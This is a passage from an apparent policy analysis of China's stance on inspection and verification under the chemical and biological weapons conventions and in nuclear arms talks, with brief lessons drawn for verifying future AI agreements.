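China's 2023 paper contains more specific complaints. One group of phosphorus chemicals, some of which go into flame retardants, now accounts for 60–70% of declared Schedule 2 facilities. China considers many of these plants low-risk and wants inspectors to return to them less often. It also noted that the number of countries with ordinary plants still awaiting a first inspection would soon drop from 50 to 30, leaving those 30 with a larger share of the inspections. China proposed treating plants as uninspected again once enough time had passed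 since their first inspection, which would bring other countries back into the selection.

These proposals would ease the burden on China, but they are not unreasonable. A plant making flame retardant for building materials may well deserve less attention than its schedule suggests. China has been willing to host inspections while arguing about the rules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it set up five temporary entry points for inspectors and received teams during public holidays.

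### Thirty-one votes to stop a challenge inspection

Under the CWC, any member can request a challenge inspection at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of the Council's members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

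A requested chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote against it, so an abstention helps the inspectors. If 11 members decline to vote against the request, it can't be blocked. A test-ban inspection, by contrast, needs 30 of 51 members to vote for it. China could count on some friendly governments to oppose a search of its territory, but it would struggle to find 31. It accepted this arrangement for chemical weapons but refused it for nuclear tests three years later.

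The search of the *Yinhe* may be one reason for the change, since it took place between the two negotiations, but it is probably not the only one. China had more to hide at a nuclear test site than at a chemical plant, and by 1996 it was in a stronger position to insist on its own terms.

The host still has considerable protection. It gets at least 12 hours' notice, and then has up to 108 hours after the team lands before it must let the inspectors inside the site, though they can watch the exits sooner. Once inside, they normally have 84 hours. Managed access also lets the host remove sensitive papers and turn off computers.

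These rules suit chemicals better than AI. Removing every chemical trace from a factory in five days would be hard, but a data centre's operator could delete or transfer a trained model in much less time. The right to turn off computers would also defeat most of the purpose of inspecting a data centre. An AI challenge inspection would need to start faster or rely on records that the operator could not alter.

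No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the CWC. Besides the usual risks of making an accusation, the accuser would be publicly embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. A violator might also hide the evidence before inspectors arrived, and the inspection could then make it look innocent. Because no state has made a request, China has never had to show whether it would honour the rule that members must accept these inspections. Its acceptance of that rule is therefore weaker evidence than the hundreds of routine inspections it has hosted.

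### American doubts about China's compliance

The United States has had reasons to consider a challenge inspection. In the mid-1990s, American officials believed that Chinese middlemen were selling Iran ingredients for poison gas. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* reported that officials lost track of the chemicals once they reached the port of Bandar Abbas, and suggested that the *Yinhe* affair might have made Washington reluctant to confront China without conclusive evidence.

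American officials have also alleged that China continued a secret chemical weapons programme after joining the CWC. In recent compliance reports, the State Department has said it cannot certify that China is meeting its obligations. It cites research at Chinese military institutions on toxins and drugs that could incapacitate people. Such work can have medical or protective purposes, and the department has not published proof that China is making weapons.

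China usually answers doubts about its compliance by pointing to its inspection record. Its military is blunter about the American reports. After the 2023 edition appeared, military spokesman Tan Kefei called the claims about nuclear experiments and sensitive biological research unfounded and "purely fabricated" (Zhang, 2023, *Chinese military opposes US' false accusations*).

The American doubts and the clean record could both be justified. Routine inspections mostly check declared industrial plants, while the State Department is concerned about research in military laboratories, much of which might never be declared. China's exports are also difficult to check, because importing and exporting countries often report different quantities of the same chemical. China attributes these discrepancies to different ways of collecting trade data. That probably explains most of them, but they still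 make a real diversion harder to notice.

### Japan's abandoned weapons

Japanese forces used chemical weapons in China during the Second World War and buried or abandoned many more there when they were defeated. China has found them at more than 120 places in 18 provincial-level regions, and says they have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war. The CWC requires Japan to destroy the weapons and pay for the work.

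This gives China an unusual reason to want inspectors on its territory, because they check whether Japan is meeting its obligations. China had received 146 inspections concerning these weapons by April 2023. In 2023 as a whole, it received 12, and operators destroyed more than 20,000 items (Tan, *中国代表团团长谈践大使在《禁止化学武器公约》第28届缔约国大会一般性辩论中的发言*, 2023). The OPCW's Director-General and diplomats from 12 countries visited sites in Jilin province between 31 August and 5 September 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026*, 2026).

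Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons it left in China, and China warns that it may miss a fifth in 2027. At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, Chinese diplomats complained that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). They want Japan to provide more money and staff, share accurate information on burial sites, and treat polluted soil and water. The work is underfunded, and it is also hard because the shells have been corroding for eighty years and workers often find them by accident. China acknowledged in 2003 that Japan had made considerable efforts.

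Shen has called for the OPCW to strengthen its monitoring and verification of the destruction, which China rarely requests when it is the one being inspected. The lesson for AI is that China would be keener on inspection if it revealed something China wanted to know about others. Visits to American data centres might do that, but a system that mainly checked Chinese ones would not.

### Opposition to naming attackers

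China has tried to stop the OPCW from saying who carried out chemical attacks. During the war in Syria, OPCW investigators could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, while a joint OPCW-UN body identified those responsible. That body closed in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 a special conference of CWC members gave the task to the OPCW, and China and 23 other states voted against the decision.

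The OPCW then set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which has blamed several attacks on the Syrian air force under the government of the time. China voted against measures on Syria in 2020 and 2021. It also opposed the OPCW's budget for five years running because the budget included money for identifying attackers. China still kept paying its share, which had reached about 15% of the total by 2023, making China the second-largest contributor.

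China argues that the CWC gives the OPCW no power to name attackers, and Shen repeated in March 2026 that doing so exceeds the organisation's mandate. The treaty does not explicitly mention a team to identify attackers. Supporters of the team reply that the treaty requires the conference of member states to oversee compliance and act on violations, which would be difficult if nobody could say who was responsible.

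China also objects to how members make decisions. *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) complains that members too readily call votes instead of seeking consensus. The treaty allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. If members always waited for consensus, any government could block an unwelcome finding about itself or a friendly state.

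Legal principle and political interest both support China's position, so it is hard to tell which matters more to China. That position would still allow inspectors to collect samples and report whether an attack took place. In an AI agreement, China might similarly let inspectors report that a data centre's records did not match its declaration, but resist giving them authority to name the government that had broken the rules. It would also want any such authority written into the agreement at the start, because it has strongly objected to the OPCW gaining it by a vote twenty-one years after the treaty took effect.

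## The Biological Weapons Convention: China's positions on a verification protocol

China has received chemical weapons inspectors hundreds of times, but nobody inspects its laboratories for biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors in any country. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, making and keeping such weapons. For more than twenty years China has called for a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would add verification. The United States rejected the only full draft. China's position may be the best sign that it would welcome AI inspection, but only if it would still want the protocol once the United States agreed to it.

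### Why there are no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention leaves each government to police its own compliance. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) quotes an early conference document that described the treaty as relying on "national rather than on international means of verification". A member that suspects another of a breach can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. China therefore did not have to open its territory to inspection when it joined on 15 November 1984.

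The weakness of this arrangement became plain in the early 1990s, when Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run a huge secret programme after joining the treaty, and UN inspectors uncovered another in Iraq. A group of government experts known as VEREX then studied 21 possible verification measures and reported in September 1993 that some would help.

Biology is even harder to verify than nuclear material or chemicals. Living organisms reproduce and die, so inspectors cannot compare what enters a facility with what leaves it, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's meeting reports. A frozen vial can be enough to start production. The tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Staff can sterilise it before inspectors arrive, though sensitive tests may still find genetic traces.

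The ban also depends on purpose. Members may keep dangerous organisms for peaceful uses, in types and quantities that fit those uses, so an inspector who finds anthrax in a freezer still has to work out why it is there. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) warns that pathogen lists and facility visits are increasingly inadequate now that biotechnology and AI have changed the possible threats.

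Drug companies also worry that a visitor could take a sample of a valuable production strain and grow more of it, much as someone who copied an AI model would have the whole product. In this respect, biology is probably closer to AI than any other technology China has negotiated over.

### What China wanted from the protocol

A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members of the convention, to negotiate a protocol. The group met from January 1995 until the summer of 2001. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1999) provided for declarations, investigations, a new international organisation and technical cooperation, and included lists of dangerous agents and equipment.

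China took part in the detailed drafting. In July 1995 it submitted a paper on definitions, which is in the records of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Definitions mattered because a precise list of banned items would give inspectors something to check, but might suggest that anything not listed was allowed.

China helped to write the rules on declarations. China's *Declaration formats* (1998) dealt with the information states should give about their biological defence programmes, which develop vaccines, detectors and other protection. China's *Proposed text for article 3, Declarations* (1998) followed in September. The United States had a large defence programme, so China could expect to learn a good deal from such declarations, though it would also have to make its own.

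China was more guarded about visits to laboratories. In a joint statement in Beijing in June 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin backed a protocol with practical and effective compliance measures. They added that these measures should avoid abuse and protect sensitive information unrelated to biological weapons. This wording left visits possible but gave either government grounds to keep them short and limit what visitors saw. China had made the same two arguments, about abuse and secrecy, in the test-ban talks two years earlier.

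China's caution about investigations is clearest in its later statements on a separate UN procedure, which lets the Secretary-General send experts to examine a suspected chemical or biological attack. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2008) called such investigations highly sensitive politically and wanted to restrict the procedure to alleged use by sovereign states. China has nonetheless nominated experts for it, according to the ministry's *The UN Secretary General's Mechanism on Investigation of Alleged Use* (2024), and has twice hosted laboratory exercises. As with nuclear safeguards, China has been more willing to supply expertise than to expand investigators' powers.

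On export controls, by contrast, China wanted the protocol to do more. Along with many developing countries, it objected to the Australia Group, through which mostly Western governments informally coordinate export licences for dangerous chemicals, pathogens and related equipment. The critics argued that treaty members should be able to buy biotechnology for peaceful purposes without a group outside the treaty deciding who could be trusted. China was not against export controls as such, since it introduced its own on these items in 2002. In 2016 it proposed a system under the BWC that would combine export control with international cooperation, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

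### The American rejection in 2001

By early 2001 the negotiators' text still contained hundreds of unresolved alternatives. The Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise that included declarations, short visits to randomly chosen declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. In May, China joined Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka in a statement insisting that the older text remain the basis for negotiation. China had therefore not accepted the compromise when the United States rejected it and ended the negotiations.

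On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the group that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would not make cheating much easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The first objection reflected how hard biology is to verify, and the second resembled the concern about sensitive information that Clinton and Jiang had shared in 1998.

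Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the group worked by consensus, so it stopped. China says it regretted the failure. The American decision also meant that China never had to say whether it would accept the visits and investigations Tóth proposed, so its final answer is unknown.

### Two decades of calls for a binding treaty

China has since called repeatedly for new negotiations at international meetings. In September 2021 its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called for the next review conference to restart work on the protocol and for the United States to explain its position, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021). The next month, China and Russia issued a joint statement on strengthening the treaty. Many developing countries also repeated the call for negotiations that year, though SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, recorded a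 clear lack of consensus for it.

In October 2024, Ambassador Shen Jian told a UN committee that a verification mechanism was the most effective way to deal with doubts about compliance (Shen, 2024, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate*). He urged "some countries" to stop obstructing one and backed Kazakhstan's proposal for a permanent international body on biological weapons. He did not say which laboratories inspectors should visit, how much notice they would give or whether military sites would be included.

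In UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), Fujian Li and Yizhe Li of China Foreign Affairs University call China's stance "clear and unwavering" and present a binding, non-discriminatory mechanism as the only workable way to settle compliance concerns. Such a mechanism would provide strong verification if every state accepted it, but demanding it also gives China a reason to reject weaker measures in the meantime.

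### The Working Group since 2022

The treaty's members agreed in December 2022 to set up a Working Group on ways to strengthen it, including possible legally binding measures. This opened the first formal discussion of verification under the treaty in 20 years, according to UNIDIR (2023). *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) lists Russia's 2022 accusations about laboratories in Ukraine among the events that brought governments back to verification. China welcomed the decision to set up the group, CGTN (2022) reported.

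The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) leaves the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate intact, so members could in principle revive that group's negotiations, as China had asked in 2021.

| Session | Outcome |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Three days of debate on verification; China submits a paper |
| December 2024 | Russia stops a plan for a special conference to create two new bodies, one on science and one on cooperation |
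| August 2025 | Many delegations support a follow-on group on verification, which could meet for 20 days a year |
| December 2025 | Delegates reach page 21 of a 29-page draft report and run out of time |
| February 2026 | General agreement that a 2027 conference should create the follow-on group, but not on its scope |
| August 2026 | Agreement on almost all the remaining wording about what verification talks may cover |
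| 7–11 December 2026 | Last scheduled session |

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The remaining disputes include whether decisions in the new bodies should require consensus, and nothing is final until members accept the whole report. Success in December would only lead to more talks, in a follow-on group that would probably report to a conference in 2032. Negotiations on a treaty might start after that. Guthrie expects creating a new organisation to take at least a decade.

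Iran and Russia have done the most to delay the group's work. The United States has also resisted parts of the verification text. In February 2026 it proposed limiting verification to the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Many other delegations wanted verification to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include the promise to share biotechnology for peaceful use. In August, American diplomats again questioned the words "legally binding".

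China's December 2023 paper was titled "Verification Mechanism of the Biological Weapons Convention under New Circumstances", according to UNODA. Guthrie lists 13 papers on verification from the two sessions that discussed it before August 2025, of which Russia wrote three and China one. The count is a crude measure, but it does not suggest that China was leading the effort to turn its demand into detailed rules.

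There is also little sign that China was obstructing the effort. BWPP's *Working Group discussions on compliance and verification* (2023) records that an unnamed delegation spoke against routine inspection of industry. China's best-documented objection in 2026 concerned a code of conduct for scientists.

### The Tianjin guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are a code of principles for responsible research. Tianjin University developed them with Johns Hopkins University in the United States and an international network of science academies, and finished them in July 2021. China and Pakistan then asked the treaty's members to endorse them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*.

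The United States favoured endorsing the Tianjin guidelines in 2022, but in December 2025 it would not accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any others. In August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference to them. Iran suggested that members merely "take note" of the guidelines. China had already given up "endorse" and refused to accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

China's promotion of the guidelines shows that it wants to shape biosecurity rules, but the guidelines are voluntary and involve no inspection. The dispute also suggests how easily rivalry can spoil even a modest joint project, since American researchers had helped write the text that their government now wanted to remove.

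### Confidence-building reports and American accusations

The BWC's members have promised to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks and past weapons work. Many governments treat reporting as voluntary, and nobody inspects laboratories to check the reports. By 9 December 2025, the treaty's 189 members had submitted a record 117 reports for that year.

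China has filed a report every year since 1989, according to the US State Department. For the 2011 review conference, China agreed to "appropriate improvements" in the reports if they took account of each state's circumstances and ability to accept them. It suggested publicizing biosafety laws and each country's official contact more widely, which would reveal little about sensitive research.

The State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean that it broke the treaty after joining. American compliance reports say that the United States cannot tell whether China has eliminated this programme, and they cite the same military toxin research that worries American officials under the CWC. China denies ever having had biological weapons but has not offered access that might settle the matter, and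 the United States has not published conclusive evidence.

China declared a past chemical weapons programme, but its reports under the Biological Weapons Convention have never mentioned an offensive biological one. There may have been nothing to report, but it is also easier to omit a programme from these reports because nobody verifies them.

China has been less cautious about accusations against the United States. In November 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its claim that the United States and Ukraine were doing military biological work in Ukraine, and only China voted with Russia. According to SIPRI, the countries that abstained were protesting against Russia's manoeuvres, not expressing doubt. China's vote to investigate its main rival, on claims that persuaded few others, is weak evidence of whether it would accept an investigation at home.

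### Sincere support or a cheap position?

For AI, the relevant test of China's sincerity in supporting a protocol is whether it would open its own laboratories on terms that the United States also accepted. China may instead support verification because it expects never to face it. Its position wins favour with developing countries and makes the United States look like the obstacle, while Chinese laboratories stay closed.

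China's statements are weak evidence of whether it sincerely wants a binding protocol, because it would probably make them either way. Suppose a reader initially thinks sincerity and insincerity equally likely, and estimates that China would call for a protocol with 95% probability if sincere and 90% if not. Hearing the call should raise the reader's estimate that China is sincere only from 50% to 95 ÷ (95 + 90), or about 51%. These figures are invented, but repeating the call for twenty years adds little evidence as long as China gives up little by making it.

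China's conduct under other treaties is more informative, though mixed. China has hosted routine chemical inspections for decades, so it could plausibly accept declarations and limited visits to civilian biological plants. But in the test-ban talks, which could have given inspectors access to its most secret sites, it fought to make inspections harder to start. A biological protocol would involve both civilian and secret sites. In serious negotiations, China would most likely accept a verification system for declared civilian facilities and resist investigations based on foreign suspicions, especially at military laboratories.

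Some tests of China's sincerity do not depend on the United States acting first. Several governments held practice visits to laboratories in the 1990s, and some delegations suggested in August 2025 that new ones would help. China could invite foreign experts to a few of its sites, including a military one. If a sincere government had a 50% chance of doing this and an insincere one 10%, an invitation would raise a person's belief that China was sincere from 50% to about 83%. China could also propose exact rules on notice, sampling and access, and say that they would apply to its defence programme.

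China's response to a protocol without the United States would also help show whether it sincerely supports verification. Willing states could write one among themselves and leave it open for others to join. But that would open Chinese laboratories to inspection while American ones stayed closed, so China might refuse even if it sincerely supported verification. Accepting would therefore be stronger evidence of sincerity than refusing would be of insincerity.

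The clearest test of China's position would be an American change of mind, and there have been hints of one. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system "that everyone can trust" to verify the ban on biological weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the official who later accused China of secret nuclear tests, attended an American event on the idea in Geneva that December. The plan was still vague, and the American objections of 2026 show that Washington had not accepted a binding protocol. If Washington did offer a binding protocol limited to the weapons ban, China would have to decide whether to accept it or hold out for promises on technology and export controls. Holding out briefly would be ordinary bargaining, but letting the protocol fail over those promises would suggest that China had never much wanted inspectors.

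## Nuclear weapons: why China declines talks and what it says about verifying disarmament

China wants inspectors to enforce the ban on biological weapons, but it has never accepted limits on the size of its own nuclear forces or foreign inspection of them. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's nuclear forces for most of the years between 1988 and 2020. Their last treaty, New START, expired in February 2026, and President Trump wants a new one that includes China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China's refusal matters for AI because Beijing could come to guard its most advanced models as closely as it guards its warheads.

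### Three reasons for staying out

On 16 October 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about Trump's remark that he was consulting China and Russia on "denuclearisation". Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to ifeng.com's *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应* (2026). She gave two of China's usual reasons, that its forces are on a quite different scale from those of the United States and Russia, and that the United States has a special duty to disarm first.

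China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, made the second point at the United Nations the same day. He called for drastic cuts by the state with the largest nuclear arsenal, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He evidently meant the United States, although Russia has slightly more warheads by independent estimates.

China's view of how deep those cuts must be has changed. In 1982 it proposed that the other nuclear powers join in once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. Both arsenals have since shrunk by far more than half, and China no longer uses that figure. In 2020 Fu Cong, then its senior arms control official, said China would gladly join if the United States came down to China's level. In November 2026 Trump told Fox News that the Chinese ask whether he will cut 2,000 weapons, according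 to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Such a cut would leave the United States with about 3,000, nearly five times China's present total. Trump may have been imprecise, but negotiators could bargain over a number more easily than over China's official condition that all nuclear-weapon states should join "when conditions are ripe".

China's third reason is that it already offers a better kind of openness by promising never to use nuclear weapons first. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls this promise the most practical measure of transparency. China is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states to make the promise unconditionally. It sent the other four a draft treaty on mutual no-first-use in January 1994 and proposed one again in 2024. The promise tells other governments something about Chinese policy, but no inspector can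 check what leaders would do in a war. Inspectors could check related practices, such as whether China stores its warheads apart from its missiles, but China has not proposed that.

China also seems to withhold arms control talks because of other disputes. Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The balance of nuclear forces had hardly changed in the meantime. China could withhold talks on AI in the same way.

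### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Russia's President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists this as the last of four points, after UN reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. It contains no limit on weapons, no inspections and no timetable.

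At the summit, Xi did not repeat that the larger powers must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The Arms Control Association noticed the omission, which could be a sign of flexibility. Xi may also have left the demand out as a courtesy to his guests. Mao had called participation impossible a month earlier.

The five nuclear-weapon states have held a regular dialogue, known as the P5 process, since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on disarmament. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, makes this point in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) and calls the summit a missed opportunity. China coordinated the P5 process from August 2024 to August 2025, convened a meeting of experts in Dubai and led work on two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms. It is therefore willing to discuss nuclear policy, provided that its weapons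 are not counted.

Kimball proposes that all five states freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate. China would find this hard to accept because its arsenal is growing and a freeze would lock in its present disadvantage.

### Why inspection costs the smaller side more

A nuclear force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive to strike back. Because a country with a few hundred weapons can't rely on numbers as much as one with thousands can, it depends more on hiding its weapons and loses more when an inspector learns where they are.

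Suppose one country has 100 missile launchers and another has 1,000, and each launcher holds one missile. Inspections reveal where 90% of each country's launchers are, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy each launcher.

| | Smaller force | Larger force |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Launchers the attacker can find | 90 | 900 |
| Warheads needed to destroy them | 180 | 1,800 |
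| Missiles that survive | 10 | 100 |
| Missiles left if defences stop 10 | 0 | 90 |

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. A country at that limit would have more than enough to attack the smaller force, but too few to destroy all the launchers it had found in the larger one. If both forces had undergone the same inspections, the smaller country would have only ten missiles left to retaliate with after an attack, and missile defences might stop all of them, while the larger country would still have at least 100. This helps explain why China objects so strongly to American missile defence, including the "Golden Dome" system that Trump launched in 2025.

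*How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) describes a Chinese version of this argument. Chinese strategists have seen most measures to reduce nuclear risk as counterproductive, because such measures would make China's ability to retaliate less secure. Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that greater openness would not necessarily be a good sign, since it might mean China was moving away from a defensive posture.

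The argument is sound for the positions of mobile launchers and submarines, which an attacker could use, but weak for the total number of warheads, which would help an attacker little. In 2021 Britain, whose arsenal is much smaller than China's, announced a ceiling of 260 warheads without revealing where its submarines were. China publishes no total. Base-by-base declarations are harder to give, because the detail that makes them easy for an inspector to check is also useful to an attacker.

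Negotiators have found ways to reduce that risk. START I required Moscow to keep its mobile missiles in declared areas in normal times but let it disperse them in a crisis. Inspectors could therefore count the launchers without knowing where they would be in a war. Under similar rules, China would still have to trust that it would have time to disperse its own launchers.

A country behind in AI could similarly argue that a full count of its chips would show a stronger rival how far behind it is and where a further export ban would hurt most.

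### Does the argument weaken as China's arsenal grows?

China has nearly doubled its nuclear arsenal in six years, according to SIPRI's estimates. Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026) reported the 2026 figures.

| Country | Warheads, January 2020 | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 320 | 620 |
| United States | 5,800 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 6,375 | 5,420 |

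The United States had about 18 times as many warheads as China in 2020 and about eight times as many in 2026. These ratios count retired warheads awaiting dismantling. The US government put its active stockpile at 3,748 warheads in 2023, about six times China's present total. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would narrow the gap further.

A larger force would survive an attack more easily, so China should be able to risk more openness. Rust reports that Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in 2025 that China might be entering a period in which it was confident enough in its arsenal to take part in reducing nuclear risks. The new dialogue fits that prediction. So do the talks about reciprocal visits to nuclear sites that CNN reported in October 2026, especially if China did raise the idea first.

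China is also improving its early warning and its ability to respond rapidly. If it could launch its missiles before an attack reached them, it would depend less on hiding them. It might then find some inspections more acceptable, but the danger of a launch on a false alarm would also increase.

Official policy does not yet reflect these changes. The Foreign Ministry maintained in April 2026 that China's force was nowhere near the size of the American or Russian one, which was true but will become less persuasive with each new estimate. China has another reason to stay silent while it is building, because publishing a total now would give its rivals early warning of how large a force it planned. Mokry (2026), in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, points out that ambiguity leaves China free to keep modernising. If this is the main motive, China may become more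 open once the build-up slows, but if it mainly fears a disarming strike, its attitude will depend more on American missile defence than on the size of its own force.

### The terms China sets for verification

In May 2025, China set out its policy on how inspectors should verify nuclear disarmament, after the United Nations asked governments about a proposed group of scientific and technical experts on the subject. *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025), a short reply from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, begins by accepting that effective verification makes disarmament treaties more credible, then mostly lists conditions.

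China's firmest condition is that verification "must be coupled to specific nuclear disarmament treaties". It opposes a universal template and does not want the experts to create standard models "directly or in disguised form". A reasonable argument for this is that a method designed for one treaty could be useless or needlessly intrusive for another. Inspectors must count launchers under a treaty that limits missiles, but under one that abolishes warheads they must confirm that an object is a real warhead and then follow it through dismantling.

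The condition also makes China's position circular. China will not yet negotiate a treaty that limits its weapons, and it does not want governments to develop verification measures apart from a treaty. If every government took this position, negotiators might start talks with no tested methods, and any government could then cite the lack of them as a reason for delay.

The test ban shows that technical work on verification can be useful before treaty negotiations begin. In 1976, almost twenty years before those negotiations, an international group of seismologists began studying how to detect nuclear explosions, and its experiments shaped the network that now monitors the ban. Much of today's research on verifying AI agreements is at a similar stage. If China applied its nuclear principles to AI, it could join that research but would object if other governments tried to adopt a standard inspection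 system before China had helped negotiate the limit being verified.

China also wants the expert group to work by consensus under the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva. The conference would authorise the group, guide its work, consider its reports and decide whether to renew its mandate. Since the conference also works by consensus, any member could stop the group from starting or continuing. The conference has produced no treaty since the test-ban talks of 1996. Consensus would protect China from being outvoted, as it feared it would be in those talks, but other governments could also use it to obstruct the work.

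The reply also lists balance, non-discrimination and non-proliferation as principles. The last is meant to prevent inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons from learning how to build one while checking that another country has dismantled a weapon. China also wants the group to begin with easier tasks, and it warns that talking about verification cannot replace disarmament.

In its April 2026 report to the NPT's members, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the rule about specific treaties and the objection to a template. It went slightly further than in 2025, when it had written that an expert group "could be established". It now supported establishing one, still within the Conference on Disarmament. China had also taken part in two earlier UN expert groups on verification and voted for General Assembly resolutions on the subject.

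### Openness about intentions

In its April report, the ministry is more cautious about transparency than about verification. It insists that openness be voluntary and gradual, and argues that disclosing sensitive information can help weapons spread. That is true of warhead designs, but it is hard to see how disclosing the total number of warheads would help anyone build a bomb.

The examples of openness in the report are selective. At a military parade in September 2025, China displayed its land, sea and air nuclear missiles together for the first time, which showed foreign analysts what types it had but not how many. In March 2026 it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the 816 plant in Chongqing, an underground nuclear site that builders abandoned when it was 85% complete. The government presented the visit as proof of restraint. The visit showed that China could open a former weapons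 site, but this site had few secrets left to protect.

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published the government's first white paper devoted to arms control in twenty years. The office argues that openness about "intentions and policies" has the most practical value at present, and that no measure to reduce nuclear risk can suit every nuclear-weapon state. The second argument is much like the objection to a verification template.

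Mokry finds nothing in the white paper on the size of China's nuclear forces, ceilings on them or verification. She concludes that China treats transparency as a matter of national discretion, not as an obligation to other states. Yet in the same paper the government calls for verifiable cuts by the largest nuclear powers and supports effective verification of the biological weapons ban. It also promotes international rules on military AI, but Mokry notes that its proposals for new technologies largely lack mechanisms for monitoring compliance.

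### A treaty to stop making weapons material

China comes closest to accepting inspection of its nuclear weapons complex in its position on a proposed fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. China wants the treaty to be multilateral, non-discriminatory and "internationally and effectively verifiable", in the words of its April 2026 report.

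Taken literally, this would open far more of China to inspection than its voluntary offer agreement does. To confirm that no new material was going into bombs, inspectors would need access to enrichment and reprocessing plants, including those China now leaves off its list. They might also have to visit a former weapons plant to check that it had not restarted. China could not remove a plant from inspection whenever it liked, and the other nuclear-weapon states would have the same obligations.

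But China sets conditions that make this position unlikely to be tested soon. It insists that only the Conference on Disarmament may negotiate the treaty. In the white paper, it adds that members must first agree on a balanced programme of work that also covers subjects such as nuclear disarmament and weapons in space. It also says all the key states must take part. Pakistan has blocked negotiations in the conference since 2009 because a ban on new production would leave India with a larger stock than Pakistan. China can therefore support a verified treaty with little risk of having to host inspectors soon.

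China could take the simpler step of declaring a halt, which would not need Pakistan's agreement. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they have stopped making fissile material for weapons. China seems to have stopped decades ago but has never formally promised not to start again. A promise would limit its options just as its civilian plutonium programme grows. China's reluctance suggests that it wants to keep those options, and is better evidence of its present intentions than its support for a treaty that nobody is negotiating.

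### Notices of missile launches

A government gives a launch notice before a missile test so that another country's radar operators don't mistake the test for an attack. The notice requires no inspectors and reveals little that satellites would not soon detect. China accepts this practice but prefers to choose who receives its notices and on what terms.

China and Russia signed an agreement in 2009 to notify each other of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and in December 2020 they extended it by ten years. China has no equivalent agreement with the United States. Before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, it voluntarily notified the United States, Russia and other countries.

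China's next widely discussed test, of a submarine-launched intercontinental missile in July 2026, led to a dispute. China Daily's *US false missile test narrative exposes blatant double standards* (2026) reports that the United States and about 40 other countries criticised China at the Conference on Disarmament on 11 August and asked all states to give 24 hours' notice of launches. They cited the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles. Li Chijiang replied that China had never joined the code and was not bound by it. The Chinese government also said it had notified the United States and others in advance.

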